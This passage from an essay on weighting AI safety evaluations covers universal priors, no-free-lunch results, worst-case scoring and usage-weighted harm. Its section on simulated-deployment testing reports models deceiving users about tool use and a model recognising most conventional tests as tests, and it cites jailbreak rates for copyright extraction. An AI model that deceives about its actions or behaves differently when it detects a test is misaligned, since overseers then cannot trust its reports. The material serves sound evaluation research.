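The invariance theorem seems to limit how much the choice of machine matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program. If a translator from machine U to machine V takes c bits, then any description that works on U also works on V with those c bits added in front, so an object's complexity is at most c bits higher on V than on U, however complex the object is. With a translator of 100 bits, a description of a million bits grows by at most 0.01%. This is why people who study data compression can mostly ignore the choice of machine.

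But the score weights each task by 2 to the power of minus the length, so adding a constant to the length multiplies the weight by a constant factor. An extra 100 bits divide a task's weight by about 10^30. Even if translators in both directions took only 10 bits, one task's weight could grow by a factor of 1,024 while another's shrank by the same factor, changing their relative weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that the order of two agents can depend on the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple.

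Eight years later Hutter and another colleague examined how bad the effect could be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine. They proved that

- on another machine's weights, AIXI can score as close to zero as one likes, while other agents score close to 1;
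- any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes as close as one likes to the highest score on some machine.

The first result uses an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other leads to the full reward forever. The construction gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and shrinks all the original weights to a thousandth of their size. Every environment still has some weight, so the new weights still count as universal, but AIXI now scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

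For the second result, Leike and Hutter give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but withholds all rewards once the agent deviates. The distorted machine can still be close to the original in one direction, since ten extra bits are enough for it to run the original's programs if it leaves a thousandth of the weight for everything else. In the other direction, the translator can be much longer because it has to contain the fixed policy.

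Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, but to exclude them we would need to define a natural machine, which is hard to do. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine leaves open which machine is standard. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the choice of weights as a problem for AIXI and mentions making the agent explore more as a remedy. That may help an agent that starts with bad assumptions, but it doesn't help a tester choose the weights of a score.

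The order of A and B can reverse even without absurd machines, because two ordinary programming languages could easily differ by one bit in how they describe two tasks.

Dominance, which ranks one system above another without any weights, doesn't help either. It can rank some pairs of systems on a short list of tasks, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. Wherever two agents act differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. For example, whenever two medical assistants give different advice, there is some conceivable patient for whom the usually careful advice would be fatal.

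### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s suggest that all methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the first ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes a simple version for algorithms that learn to give yes-or-no answers. If every possible learning situation is equally likely, every such algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2.

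To see why, suppose a learner sees the correct answers to three of four yes-or-no questions. Two answer keys fit these answers, one with "yes" for the fourth question and one with "no". If both keys are equally likely, any guess is right half the time, whatever reasoning led to it.

The equivalent for safety would be to treat every way of assigning harm to answers as equally likely. A world in which a tenfold overdose heals and the right dose kills would count as much as the real one. Every assistant would then get the same safety score, including one that answers at random.

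But the theorems need this assumption. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give exact conditions for the related problem of searching for the best option. When all problems in a finite set are equally likely, all search methods do equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which option has which value in any problem gives a problem that is also in the set. They find that the kinds of problem people actually meet are unlikely to satisfy this. For unequal probabilities, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) states the general condition that any two problems containing the same values equally often must be equally likely.

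Medicine isn't like that, since an overdose is dangerous in nearly every hospital. Legg and Hutter's weights don't meet the condition either, because a problem with an orderly pattern of values has a shorter description than a shuffled copy. So the theorems don't show that all AI systems are equally safe, and people who cite them for this usually leave out the assumption of a uniform distribution.

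The No Free Lunch theorems show that a test result is useless without some assumption about which situations are likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) considers this more important than the uniform case. One of his examples is cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several algorithms on data they haven't seen and keeping the one that does best. Without an assumption about how the problems relate to the algorithms, keeping the one that does worst works equally well. Similarly, we think a hospital would be making a mistake if it bought the assistant with the most failures on a safety test, but that judgment depends on assuming that future patients will resemble the test cases in relevant ways, which gives some tasks more weight than others.

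### The worst task

The worst-case score avoids weights by using only a system's highest harm rate:

W_i = max_t r_i(t)

Coding is the worst task for both systems, with 20 harms per 10,000 uses for A and 10 for B. B is therefore safer, and nobody had to decide how much medical advice matters compared with coding.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) is about whether one can call a system generally intelligent without naming a distribution of tasks, but its Theorem 6.4 applies to any measure of performance. By this theorem, if the list of tasks is finite, a system's lowest expected performance over all possible distributions, or ways of weighting the tasks, equals its performance on its worst task. For harm, the highest average rate that any weighting can produce is the rate on the most harmful task.

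The theorem is correct, and its proof is elementary. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is on the worst task. Majumdar states the same argument geometrically (a linear function on a simplex reaches its minimum at a corner). We used this argument earlier when we noted that A can score anywhere from 2 to 20.

Majumdar draws a stronger corollary, that there is no distribution-independent way to call a system generally intelligent just because its expected performance exceeds a fixed threshold under every distribution. This goes too far, because by the theorem a system meets that condition exactly when it exceeds the threshold on every task, and that test doesn't depend on a distribution. Likewise, "causes at most 15 harms per 10,000 uses under any weighting" is a clear statement that is true of B and false of A. Elsewhere in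 the paper, Majumdar accepts that worst-case guarantees are well defined and makes a better objection, that they are either unattainable or empty when the list of tasks is broad enough.

The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its status as general. The definition requires acceptable performance on all but a permitted share of tasks. Suppose the permitted share is 5% and a system fails only at something that nobody currently asks for. Usage would then have to shift by more than 5 percentage points before the system failed the requirement. The theorem assumes a shift larger than the permitted share, so "arbitrarily small" follows only for a system that already fails on the full permitted share. Majumdar makes a similar mistake about changes to the tasks themselves, such as rewording, concluding that a system isn't robust if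 such a change makes it noticeably worse on any share of tasks, however small. But the definition of robustness allows for some failures, and the proof works only if that allowance is zero.

The fragility here comes from the pass mark. A weighted average changes gradually. Moving 1% of the weight from medical advice to coding raises A's score by 0.18 harms, because its two rates differ by 18. A tiny shift can flip the ranking of two systems only if they were nearly tied.

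### What the worst case still needs

A worst-case score needs no weights, but it still depends on which tasks are on the list. If A causes 15 harms per 10,000 uses in legal advice and B causes 25, adding legal advice to the list raises B's worst-case score to 25 while A's stays at 20, so A now ranks as safer. A single new task can determine a worst-case score by itself, rather than contributing only a share as it would to an average.

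The score also depends on how finely the tester divides the tasks. Suppose one in ten coding requests involves a database. B causes 55 harms per 10,000 uses on these requests and 5 on the rest, which still averages 10, while A causes 20 on both. Treating database requests as a separate task makes B's worst-case score 55 and leaves A's at 20. Splitting a task never lowers a worst-case score. If every prompt counts as its own task, a system that reliably gives a harmful answer to one prompt has a harm rate of 100% on that prompt, and therefore the worst possible score.

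Finally, the rule needs a common scale, because finding a system's worst result means comparing harms from different tasks. If a medical harm is s times as bad as a coding harm, A's score is the larger of 2s and 20, and B's is the larger of 8s and 10. They are equal when s = 2.5, and above that A is safer. With averages and equal weights the ranking changed at s = 5/3, so it depends on s under either method. The scores also depend on the unit. If the two harms are equally bad and are counted per 10,000 hours instead of per 10,000 uses, A's worst result is still 20, but B's rises to 80 because medical questions are short.

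Taking the worst case does solve the problem of duplicates. Copying a task doesn't change the worst result, so nobody can influence the score by adding more tests of the same thing. Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to have this property while still using an average. In their method, an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make even the safest available system do as badly as possible. If several sets of weights qualify, the method uses the most even one. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that testers can then include every task they have. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) develops another rating method with this property and describes overlapping tasks as an important problem for language models too.

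With A and B alone, the opponent puts all the weight on coding, where both assistants do worse, so Nash averaging gives the same scores as the worst case, 20 and 10. Now suppose a new assistant, E, causes 12 harms in medical advice and only 1 in coding. Putting all the weight on coding would give E a score of just 1, so the opponent's best choice is now to put a weight of about 0.66 on medical advice. A and E then score 8.2 and B scores 8.7. Adding E has made A rank as safer than B, which can't happen with the plain worst case.

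*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two other objections to Nash averaging. The method may judge systems on just a few tasks even when data on many more are available, as happened here with coding. Also, if copying a task makes no difference to the score, a tester can't use copies to give an important task more weight. According to the paper, this is a loss because some tasks are more important than others. Scoring by the plain worst case has both defects in a stronger form.

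### When every system fails somewhere

A worst-case score can't distinguish between systems once each fails badly at something. Suppose every system has an independent 5% chance of failing completely on each task. With 12 tasks, 46% of systems would have at least one complete failure. With 100 tasks, over 99% would, so nearly all systems would share the worst possible score. The worst-case setting of the Systemic Risk Index avoids this by averaging over items, which again requires weights.

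A worst-case score taken over all possible tasks is the same for every system, so we learn nothing from it. Those tasks include situations in which every possible answer leads to disaster, where every system does equally badly. This is the safety equivalent of an environment Leike and Hutter use, which never gives any reward, whatever the agent does.

Measurement error also raises worst-case scores as the list of tasks gets longer. Suppose a system truly causes 10 harms per 10,000 uses on each of 20 tasks, and a tester tries each task 1,000 times. The tester should see about one harm per task, but about four times out of five, at least one task will show three or more by chance. The reported worst case would then be at least 30 per 10,000, three times the true rate. Comparing systems on the same list with the same number of trials reduces this problem, but the noise remains.

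Minimax regret, a rule from decision theory, deals with hopeless tasks better than the worst-case rule does. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that decision theorists agree on respecting dominance and that the hard part is choosing between options when none dominates another. The worst-case rule, which they call maximin, compares options only by their worst outcomes. Under minimax regret, an option's regret in a given situation is how much worse it does than the best option available there, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

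B causes 6 more harms than A in medical advice, and A causes 10 more than B in coding. The largest regret is therefore 10 for A and 6 for B, so B scores better again. If both assistants also caused 500 harms on a third task, their worst-case scores would be equal, but their largest regrets would still be 10 and 6, because regret measures the difference between the assistants and they don't differ on that task.

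Regret has the drawback that each system's score depends on the other systems being compared. Adding assistant E, which has a single harm in coding, raises A's largest regret from 10 to 19 although A is unchanged. Regret also doesn't work over all possible tasks. If two systems behave differently, each is penalized on some conceivable task where the other is not, so both have the greatest possible regret.

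### When one failure is enough

The worst-case rule makes most sense when a single failure is so bad that good results elsewhere can't make up for it. Suppose assistant F causes no harm on 99 tasks, but on the hundredth it gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen in 100 of every 10,000 requests. Assistant G causes 2 harms per 10,000 uses on every task, including that one. With equal weights, F averages 1 and G averages 2, so F looks twice as safe. But their worst-case scores are 100 for F and 2 for G, and most people would rather see G on the market.

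Attackers are another reason to score a system by its worst task. They look for the task on which it fails most often, and if they can choose freely, the worst-case score accurately predicts how often they succeed. The score is far too pessimistic for the clinic's staff, who aren't trying to find the assistant's weakest point. It also ignores the other tasks, so B's medical harms could rise from 8 to 10 without changing it. A tester can partly fix this by comparing systems on their second-worst tasks when their worst tasks tie.

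The example of F and G also depends on what the hundredth task is. If F's 100 failures were spelling mistakes in routine emails, its better average would be the better guide. So the rule is persuasive only once someone has decided which failures are catastrophic, and then it seems better to apply it to those alone. A regulator could set one limit for help with pathogens and another for help with attacks on power grids, and refuse any system that exceeds either. The regulator would still need a short list of tasks, chosen for how bad their failures would be.

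## Can expected harm in real use replace chosen tasks?

A regulator who sets limits for catastrophic failures still has to list them, and such limits don't help a clinic choose between two assistants that both pass. A more promising idea is to take the weights from the world. People use AI systems constantly for some tasks and hardly ever for others, and some harms are much worse than others. Anyone who knew both things could calculate each system's expected harm:

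E_i = Σ_t x(t) · r_i(t) · s(t)

Here x(t) is the exposure, the number of times a year people use a system for task t. As before, r_i(t) is the harm rate of system i, and s(t) is the severity of one harm. Each task's weight is therefore proportional to its exposure times severity.

Scoring a system by its expected harm in real use would solve several problems. A task that nobody does would drop out, because its exposure is zero. Splitting medical advice into two tasks would not change the result, because the original exposure would be divided between them. The choice of unit would not matter either, because harms per hour times hours gives the same total as harms per use times uses. But someone would have to find the exposure for each task and the severity of its harms.

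### Harms without a count of uses

Public records mostly count harms, so exposure is hard to measure even though it is a matter of fact. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a rate needs a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm, and that in most fields of AI nobody has one. If reported incidents double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but it is equally possible that people report more, detection has improved, or use has doubled.

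For example, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. But nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI influences, because employers don't have to disclose the number and vendors don't report it.

In healthcare, it is hard to decide whether to count every output of a system, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or every patient encounter in which AI plays any part. The choice can change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose one hospital's system injures 10 patients in 10,000 encounters and produces 50 outputs per encounter, while another's injures 20 patients in 10,000 encounters and produces 200 outputs per encounter. The first system is twice as safe per encounter, but the second is twice as safe per output. For expected harm, it seems better to count something that doesn't depend on the system,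 such as patients, because a system shouldn't look safer for producing more output.

Santoro considers self-driving cars the one field where the problem largely doesn't exist. Companies have to report crashes, and the cars record their miles, so regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies. This is a real advantage, but a mile on a quiet motorway is less dangerous than a mile in a city centre. Take two companies, with invented figures:

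| Company | Crashes per million motorway miles | Crashes per million city miles | City share of miles | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 4.0 | 80% | 3.4 |
| Q | 1.2 | 5.0 | 20% | 2.0 |

P is safer on both kinds of road, yet its overall rate is about 70% higher because it drives mostly in cities. So even in the best case, a fair comparison needs the miles driven on each kind of road, not just the total, and somebody has to decide how many kinds of road to distinguish.

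### What people use AI systems for

Chatbot companies have usage counts that outsiders lack, and some now publish summaries. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of its Economic Index that 35% of conversations on its Claude chat product during one week in February 2026 involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming as of June 2025. The most common topic was practical guidance, at 29%.

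These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they are eight months apart and one sorts conversations by occupation while the other sorts messages by topic. The sorting method can matter a lot. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what they produced, and code and technical work made up only about a sixth. But even a sixth is four times ChatGPT's share, so the two products probably differ in what people use them for.

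A difference of this size can reverse the order of the invented assistants. Per 10,000 uses, A causes 2 harms in medical advice and 20 in coding, and B causes 8 and 10. Suppose medical advice makes up 10% of use on both products (an invented figure), and ignore all other tasks:

| Mix of use | Medical share of the two tasks | Score of A | Score of B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% medical, 35% coding | 0.22 | 16.0 | 9.6 | B |
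| 10% medical, 4.2% coding | 0.70 | 7.3 | 8.6 | A |

The mix also changes over time. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to students' winter holidays. Personal use also rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

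A full year of data would average out the effects of weekends and tax deadlines, but not differences between countries or longer trends. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), images and other media account for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Published data also leave out some users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers messages up to September 2026, excludes the coding tool Codex and business accounts, such as those of clinics with business contracts. OpenAI warns that the dataset probably underrepresents technical work.

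### A standard mix of tasks

Multiplying each system's harm rates by its own users' exposures mixes the system's safety with its users' habits. Price statisticians avoid a similar problem by pricing the same basket of goods in both periods they compare. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its people are less likely to die at every age, so epidemiologists apply each country's death rates by age to the same standard population.

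The equivalent for AI systems is

Standardised harm of system i = Σ_t x*(t) · r_i(t) · s(t) ÷ Σ_t x*(t)

where x* is one mix of tasks that applies to every system. If both car companies drove half their miles in cities, P would have 2.5 crashes per million miles and Q would have 3.1, so P would now rank as safer, as it should.

P would rank ahead under any common mix because it is safer on both kinds of road. The order of A and B depends on which mix is the standard, so choosing that mix means choosing reference tasks. Candidates from the usage data include Claude's mix, ChatGPT's mix, and everyone's use combined. ChatGPT would count heavily in the combined mix, since OpenAI reports more than a billion users.

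A single clinic is in a better position than an agency that publishes one score for everybody, because it can take the mix of tasks from its own records and apply it to both assistants. This works as long as staff would ask for the same things whichever assistant they had, and nobody deliberately looks for either assistant's weak points.

### Tests drawn from real traffic

Real use can supply the test questions as well as the weights. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next answer. A grading model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content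 or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

Because the sample follows actual use, the share of bad answers is a forecast of their rate after release, and nobody has to weight the prompts. The team could check the forecasts by grading real conversations once the new model was out.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that had caused trouble before, and they cover only some of the categories. In those categories, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

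But a much simpler forecast did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the team compared the simulation's predictions with a forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the average measure the team had specified in advance. It was more useful where rates had changed, and was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

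The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and much less to changes in what people asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

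The method also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of simulated ones.

Outsiders can use the method with public data, though less accurately. WildChat is a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

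Coding agents are harder to test this way because they change files and call other programs. The team had a second model imitate those programs' responses, using about 120,000 work sessions of OpenAI employees. When the second model had only basic information, a checking model mistook the imitation for real responses 11.6% of the time. When it also had a copy of the code, records of past responses and other aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

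Random samples of past use contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do, so a safety score based on them would barely reflect a new ability such as paying invoices. The samples are also likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

The 20 rates also remain separate because the traffic doesn't show how many cases of calculator hacking are as bad as one piece of disallowed sexual content.

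### How bad is each harm?

For assistants A and B, the difference in expected harm is

E_B − E_A = 6 · x_m · s_m − 10 · x_c · s_c

where m stands for medical advice, c for coding, and exposure is in units of 10,000 uses. A is safer when (x_m ÷ x_c) · (s_m ÷ s_c) is greater than 5/3, the crossover we found earlier for equal weights. A severity scale therefore still does the work of a weight, and better usage data only move the point at which it tips the balance:

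| Medical uses per coding use | A is safer if a medical harm is worse than a coding harm by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 4 (the clinic) | 0.42 |
| 2.4 (10% medical, 4.2% coding) | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.29 (10% medical, 35% coding) | 5.8 |

At the clinic, exposure is almost enough to decide which system is safer. B would be safer only if a corrupted file were at least 2.4 times as bad as a wrong dose, and few people would think so. With the coding-heavy mix in the last row, the threshold is 5.8, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the harm ratio exceeds it.

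Yu and colleagues advise designers to borrow severity scales from established fields, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale from medicine and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System from software security. These scales are better than a designer's guess, but neither lets a designer compare the severity of an injury with that of a software flaw.

A scale that covered both kinds of harm would also need to define how much worse each level is than the one below. Suppose a panel puts a wrong dose at level 3 and a corrupted file at level 2. If the levels count as plain numbers, a wrong dose is 1.5 times as bad as a corrupted file, and B is safer at equal exposure. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, A is safer, even though the panel's ratings are the same.

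An average rating also depends on who is on the panel. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did.

### What a numeraire settles

Economists often compare unlike harms by expressing them all in one unit, the numeraire, which is usually money. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, examines this approach when outcomes are uncertain and have several dimensions. One must first choose a direction in the space of outcomes, such as an equal payment to every group, to define the unit. The certainty equivalent of a risk is then the sure amount in that direction that is exactly as good or bad as the risk.

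For A and B, the direction could be pairs of harms, one medical and one coding. Suppose a medical harm is as bad as four coding harms, so a pair is as bad as five. A's 2 medical and 20 coding harms are then as bad as 28 coding harms, or 5.6 pairs. B's harms are as bad as 42 coding harms, or 8.4 pairs. These are the scores A and B get with a medical weight of 0.8.

The choice of numeraire doesn't by itself determine which system is safer. If we had used bundles of two medical harms and one coding harm, both scores would have shrunk by the same factor, to 3.1 and 4.7, and A would still be safer. The order comes from the assumption that a medical harm is four times as bad as a coding harm. Similarly, using money as the unit doesn't rank the systems until somebody puts a price on harms such as a wrong dose.

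Uncertainty adds another choice. Whitmeyer asks for a certainty equivalent that depends only on how likely each outcome is, never falls when outcomes improve, and isn't affected by unrelated risks in the background. Every certainty equivalent that meets these conditions has the form

Φ(X) = ∫ K_a(q · X) dm(a, q), where K_a(Z) = (1/a) · log E[e^(aZ)]

X is the risk, and q is a set of prices that converts its several dimensions into a single amount, q · X. The number a measures attitude to risk and is negative for a cautious person. When a is 0, K_a is the average. The formula averages many such evaluations, using m to weight each combination of a and q. When the outcome is certain, only the average of the prices matters.

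Expected harm is the special case in which a is always 0. For the 1,000 clinics from earlier, expected harm is one failure a year whether the clinics fail independently or all at once. With a = −0.01, independent failures are as bad as 1.005 certain failures, while the shared flaw that makes all the clinics fail at once is as bad as 314. A health ministry that ranks systems by expected harm has chosen to treat the two situations as equally bad.

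People who agree on all trade-offs between outcomes that are certain can still disagree about risks. In Whitmeyer's example, a coin toss gives one unit to either of two groups, and the alternative gives each group half a unit. Someone who averages across the groups first gets half a unit per head in both cases and is indifferent. Someone who evaluates each group's risk separately, with a = −1, values the coin toss at 0.38 units per head and prefers the certain half unit for each.

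Kihlstrom and Mirman found a related limit in *Risk Aversion with Many Commodities* (1974). When only money is at stake, one person is more cautious than another if they would pay more to avoid the same gamble. With many goods, two people's caution can be compared only if they rank all certain outcomes the same way. Otherwise a person may refuse a gamble just because they care less about what it offers. So if two hospitals disagree about how bad a corrupted file is, they can't resolve this by agreeing on how cautious to be.

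### The probability of one catastrophe

Counting only one kind of event avoids the need to compare different harms. Nuclear engineers have long done this with core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of a reactor's operation that badly damage its core. American regulators use one per 10,000 years of operation as a benchmark. Engineers estimate the frequency by working out which failures could lead to such damage, such as a power cut followed by the failure of the backup generators, and adding up the probabilities.

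For AI, the event might be an attack that kills more than 1,000 people and that the attackers couldn't have carried out without the system. If p_i(t) is the chance that one use of system i for task t leads to it, the yearly probability is roughly

P_i ≈ Σ_t x(t) · p_i(t)

as long as the total is small. This is the expected-harm formula with a severity of 1 for the catastrophe and 0 for everything else. It could be a good score for a regulator. It wouldn't help the clinic, because wrong doses and corrupted files count for nothing.

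The probability of a catastrophe still depends on how the model is used, so it describes a deployment and not a model. A reactor-year refers to one plant with a known size, site and staff, but an AI model has no such natural unit. Suppose each use has a one in 10 trillion chance of causing the catastrophe. A company with a million uses a day would have a yearly risk of about one in 27,000, well below the nuclear benchmark. With 2.5 billion uses a day, the number of messages that United Nations University gives for ChatGPT, the same model's yearly risk would be about 9%. The probability also depends on who has access and what filters the company runs.

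Testing can't establish probabilities this small. To be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe per use is below one in 10 trillion, a tester would need about 30 trillion representative uses without one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which would help with moderately rare failures.

Because there are so few nuclear accidents to count, engineers estimate their probability by combining the failure rates of individual parts. Yu and colleagues discuss the objection that this method suits AI badly, because harm arises more from interactions between people and systems than from parts that fail at random. They reply that the same is true of all complex engineered systems, and that nuclear and aviation engineers treat their estimates as approximate and use them mainly to compare orders of magnitude. This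 is a fair defence of making such estimates, but a weaker defence of using them to rank two assistants whose risks differ by a factor of two.

### What an insurer would charge

If an insurer would charge less to cover A than B, that might seem to show that A is safer. A premium is a single amount of money, and the insurer loses money if it sets the premium too low. Insurers also routinely combine different kinds of harm, as when one policy covers both injuries and property damage.

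But insurers also need a denominator, and some would rather not take the risk. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims.

A premium also needs a policyholder. Suppose the clinic uses an assistant 10,000 times a year, 8,000 of them for medical advice. A software firm also has 10,000 uses, 9,000 of them for coding, and its policy doesn't cover medical advice. A medical harm costs the clinic's insurer $3,000 on average, because most patients never claim, and a coding harm costs either insurer $1,000:

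| Policyholder | Expected claims with A | Expected claims with B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | $8,800 | $21,200 |
| Software firm | $18,000 | $9,000 |

The clinic pays less to insure A, and the software firm pays less to insure B. An insurer could instead cover the developer for harms to all its users, but the premium would depend on those users' mix of tasks.

Premiums also reflect legal liability rather than harm itself. The same assistant would be cheaper to insure in a country whose courts award little to injured patients. If a policy pays at most $10 million, every disaster above that amount counts the same toward the premium.

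### From test scores to dollars

Yu and colleagues worked through the whole translation from a benchmark to real use with published numbers. They did it in two steps, first adding exposure and then money. In the first step, they multiplied the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat. These are the figures for two of their 20 models, an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o:

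| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Refusals by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 72.3% | 68.2% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 55.0% | 48.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo refuses more often than GPT-4o in three of the four categories, and its unweighted average refusal rate is higher (64.9% against 62.1%). But when the categories are weighted by real use, GPT-3.5 Turbo would give a harmful answer to 382 of every 10,000 requests, and GPT-4o to 342. Sexual content has 86% of the weight, so it determines which model ranks higher. Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models, but this holds only within a single category.

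That weight may reflect who wanted free access to a chatbot in 2023 more than use today, and the team warns about bias in the sample. The totals also treat all harmful answers as equally bad. If a harmful answer about violence or extremism were more than about nine times as bad as one on any other topic, GPT-3.5 Turbo would again be the safer model.

The second step estimates what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests a day. The calculation multiplies five numbers:

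| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that get GPT-4 Turbo to reproduce protected text | 0.6% |
| Share of requests that are jailbreaks | about 1% |
| Lawsuits per takedown notice | about 0.2% |
| Requests per year | 3.65 million |
| Typical court award | $31,591 |

The result is about $13,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to the order of $10,000. They present this as an illustration and encourage others to put in their own figures. Several of the team's figures are rough. For example, they treat every jailbreak as an attempt to get protected text, which raises the estimate, but they also leave out people who simply ask for the text, which lowers it.

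The choice of average award matters more. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is reasonable for a typical case but too low for calculating an expected cost, because a few enormous awards raise the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, as the team's risk levels suggest, their ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost is about $165,000 a year.

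Both figures measure the platform's liability. There is only about one lawsuit for every 500 takedown notices, so the harm to nearly all the authors whose work the system copies would add nothing to the total.

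## If tasks must be chosen, how should they be chosen and reported?

Even a clinic with perfect records of how it uses an AI system needs somebody to judge how bad a wrong dose is. Among testers who accept that such judgments are unavoidable, some would build them into one published score and state its basis. Others would publish the results for each task and leave readers to combine them.

### One score or separate results?

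The case for one score is that buyers will combine the results anyway. A hospital that signs a contract for one assistant has weighed the assistant's medical errors against its coding errors, even if nobody wrote the weights down. Outsiders can criticize published weights and recalculate the score with different ones, which they can't do with a purchasing committee's private impression. Ravallion criticized development indices but asked their producers to state the trade-offs rather than stop producing them.

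The World Bank, by contrast, replaced Doing Business with a report that has no overall score. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) presents a small test of how models handle ambiguous or conflicting instructions. Reynolds reports each criterion separately and warns against using the results to rank vendors or as a universal safety score. Explaining what a score is based on also helps only readers who understand the explanation. Fewer than half of the volunteers who explored the Systemic Risk Index dashboard agreed that they understood what its score does not represent.

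Whether the designer or the user of a score should choose the weights depends largely on what the user knows about the tasks. The clinic knows its own mix of tasks, so its weights would probably be better than a designer's. A journalist comparing nine companies has no such records and may do better with the designer's weights than with a guess. It seems reasonable to publish separate results in every case, and to add a single score only for a use that the publisher names.

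### Weights for a named use

Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, publishes a leaderboard that works this way. Readers start with generic scores and can then select an industry. Each benchmark has relevance ratings for particular uses, such as diagnostic support or contract analysis, and these ratings determine its weight in the capability and safety scores. The company benefits if firms decide that generic leaderboards aren't enough.

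Relevance ratings are a rough way to set weights. Per 10,000 uses, the invented assistant A causes 2 harms in medical advice and 20 in coding, while B causes 8 and 10. Suppose the clinic rates medical tests 5 out of 5 for relevance and coding tests 3. The medical weight is then 5/8, or 0.625, and the two assistants tie. If the clinic lowers the coding rating to 2, A ranks as safer, and if it raises the rating to 4, B does.

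The ratings also measure relevance, not expected harm. A test can be highly relevant to a use because it is informative, even if the failures it detects are rare or mild. Some tests seem relevant to almost every use, and a test rated highly everywhere does little to adapt a score to one industry. In its explanations, Credo AI calls MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, important for at least 18 uses, including drug safety, property valuation and autonomous defence systems.

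Credo AI thinks the best way to evaluate a system is to test it on exactly the work it will do. It offers weighted benchmarks instead because most organisations lack the expertise to run such tests and few public benchmarks cover a specific industry.

### Minimum requirements before ranking

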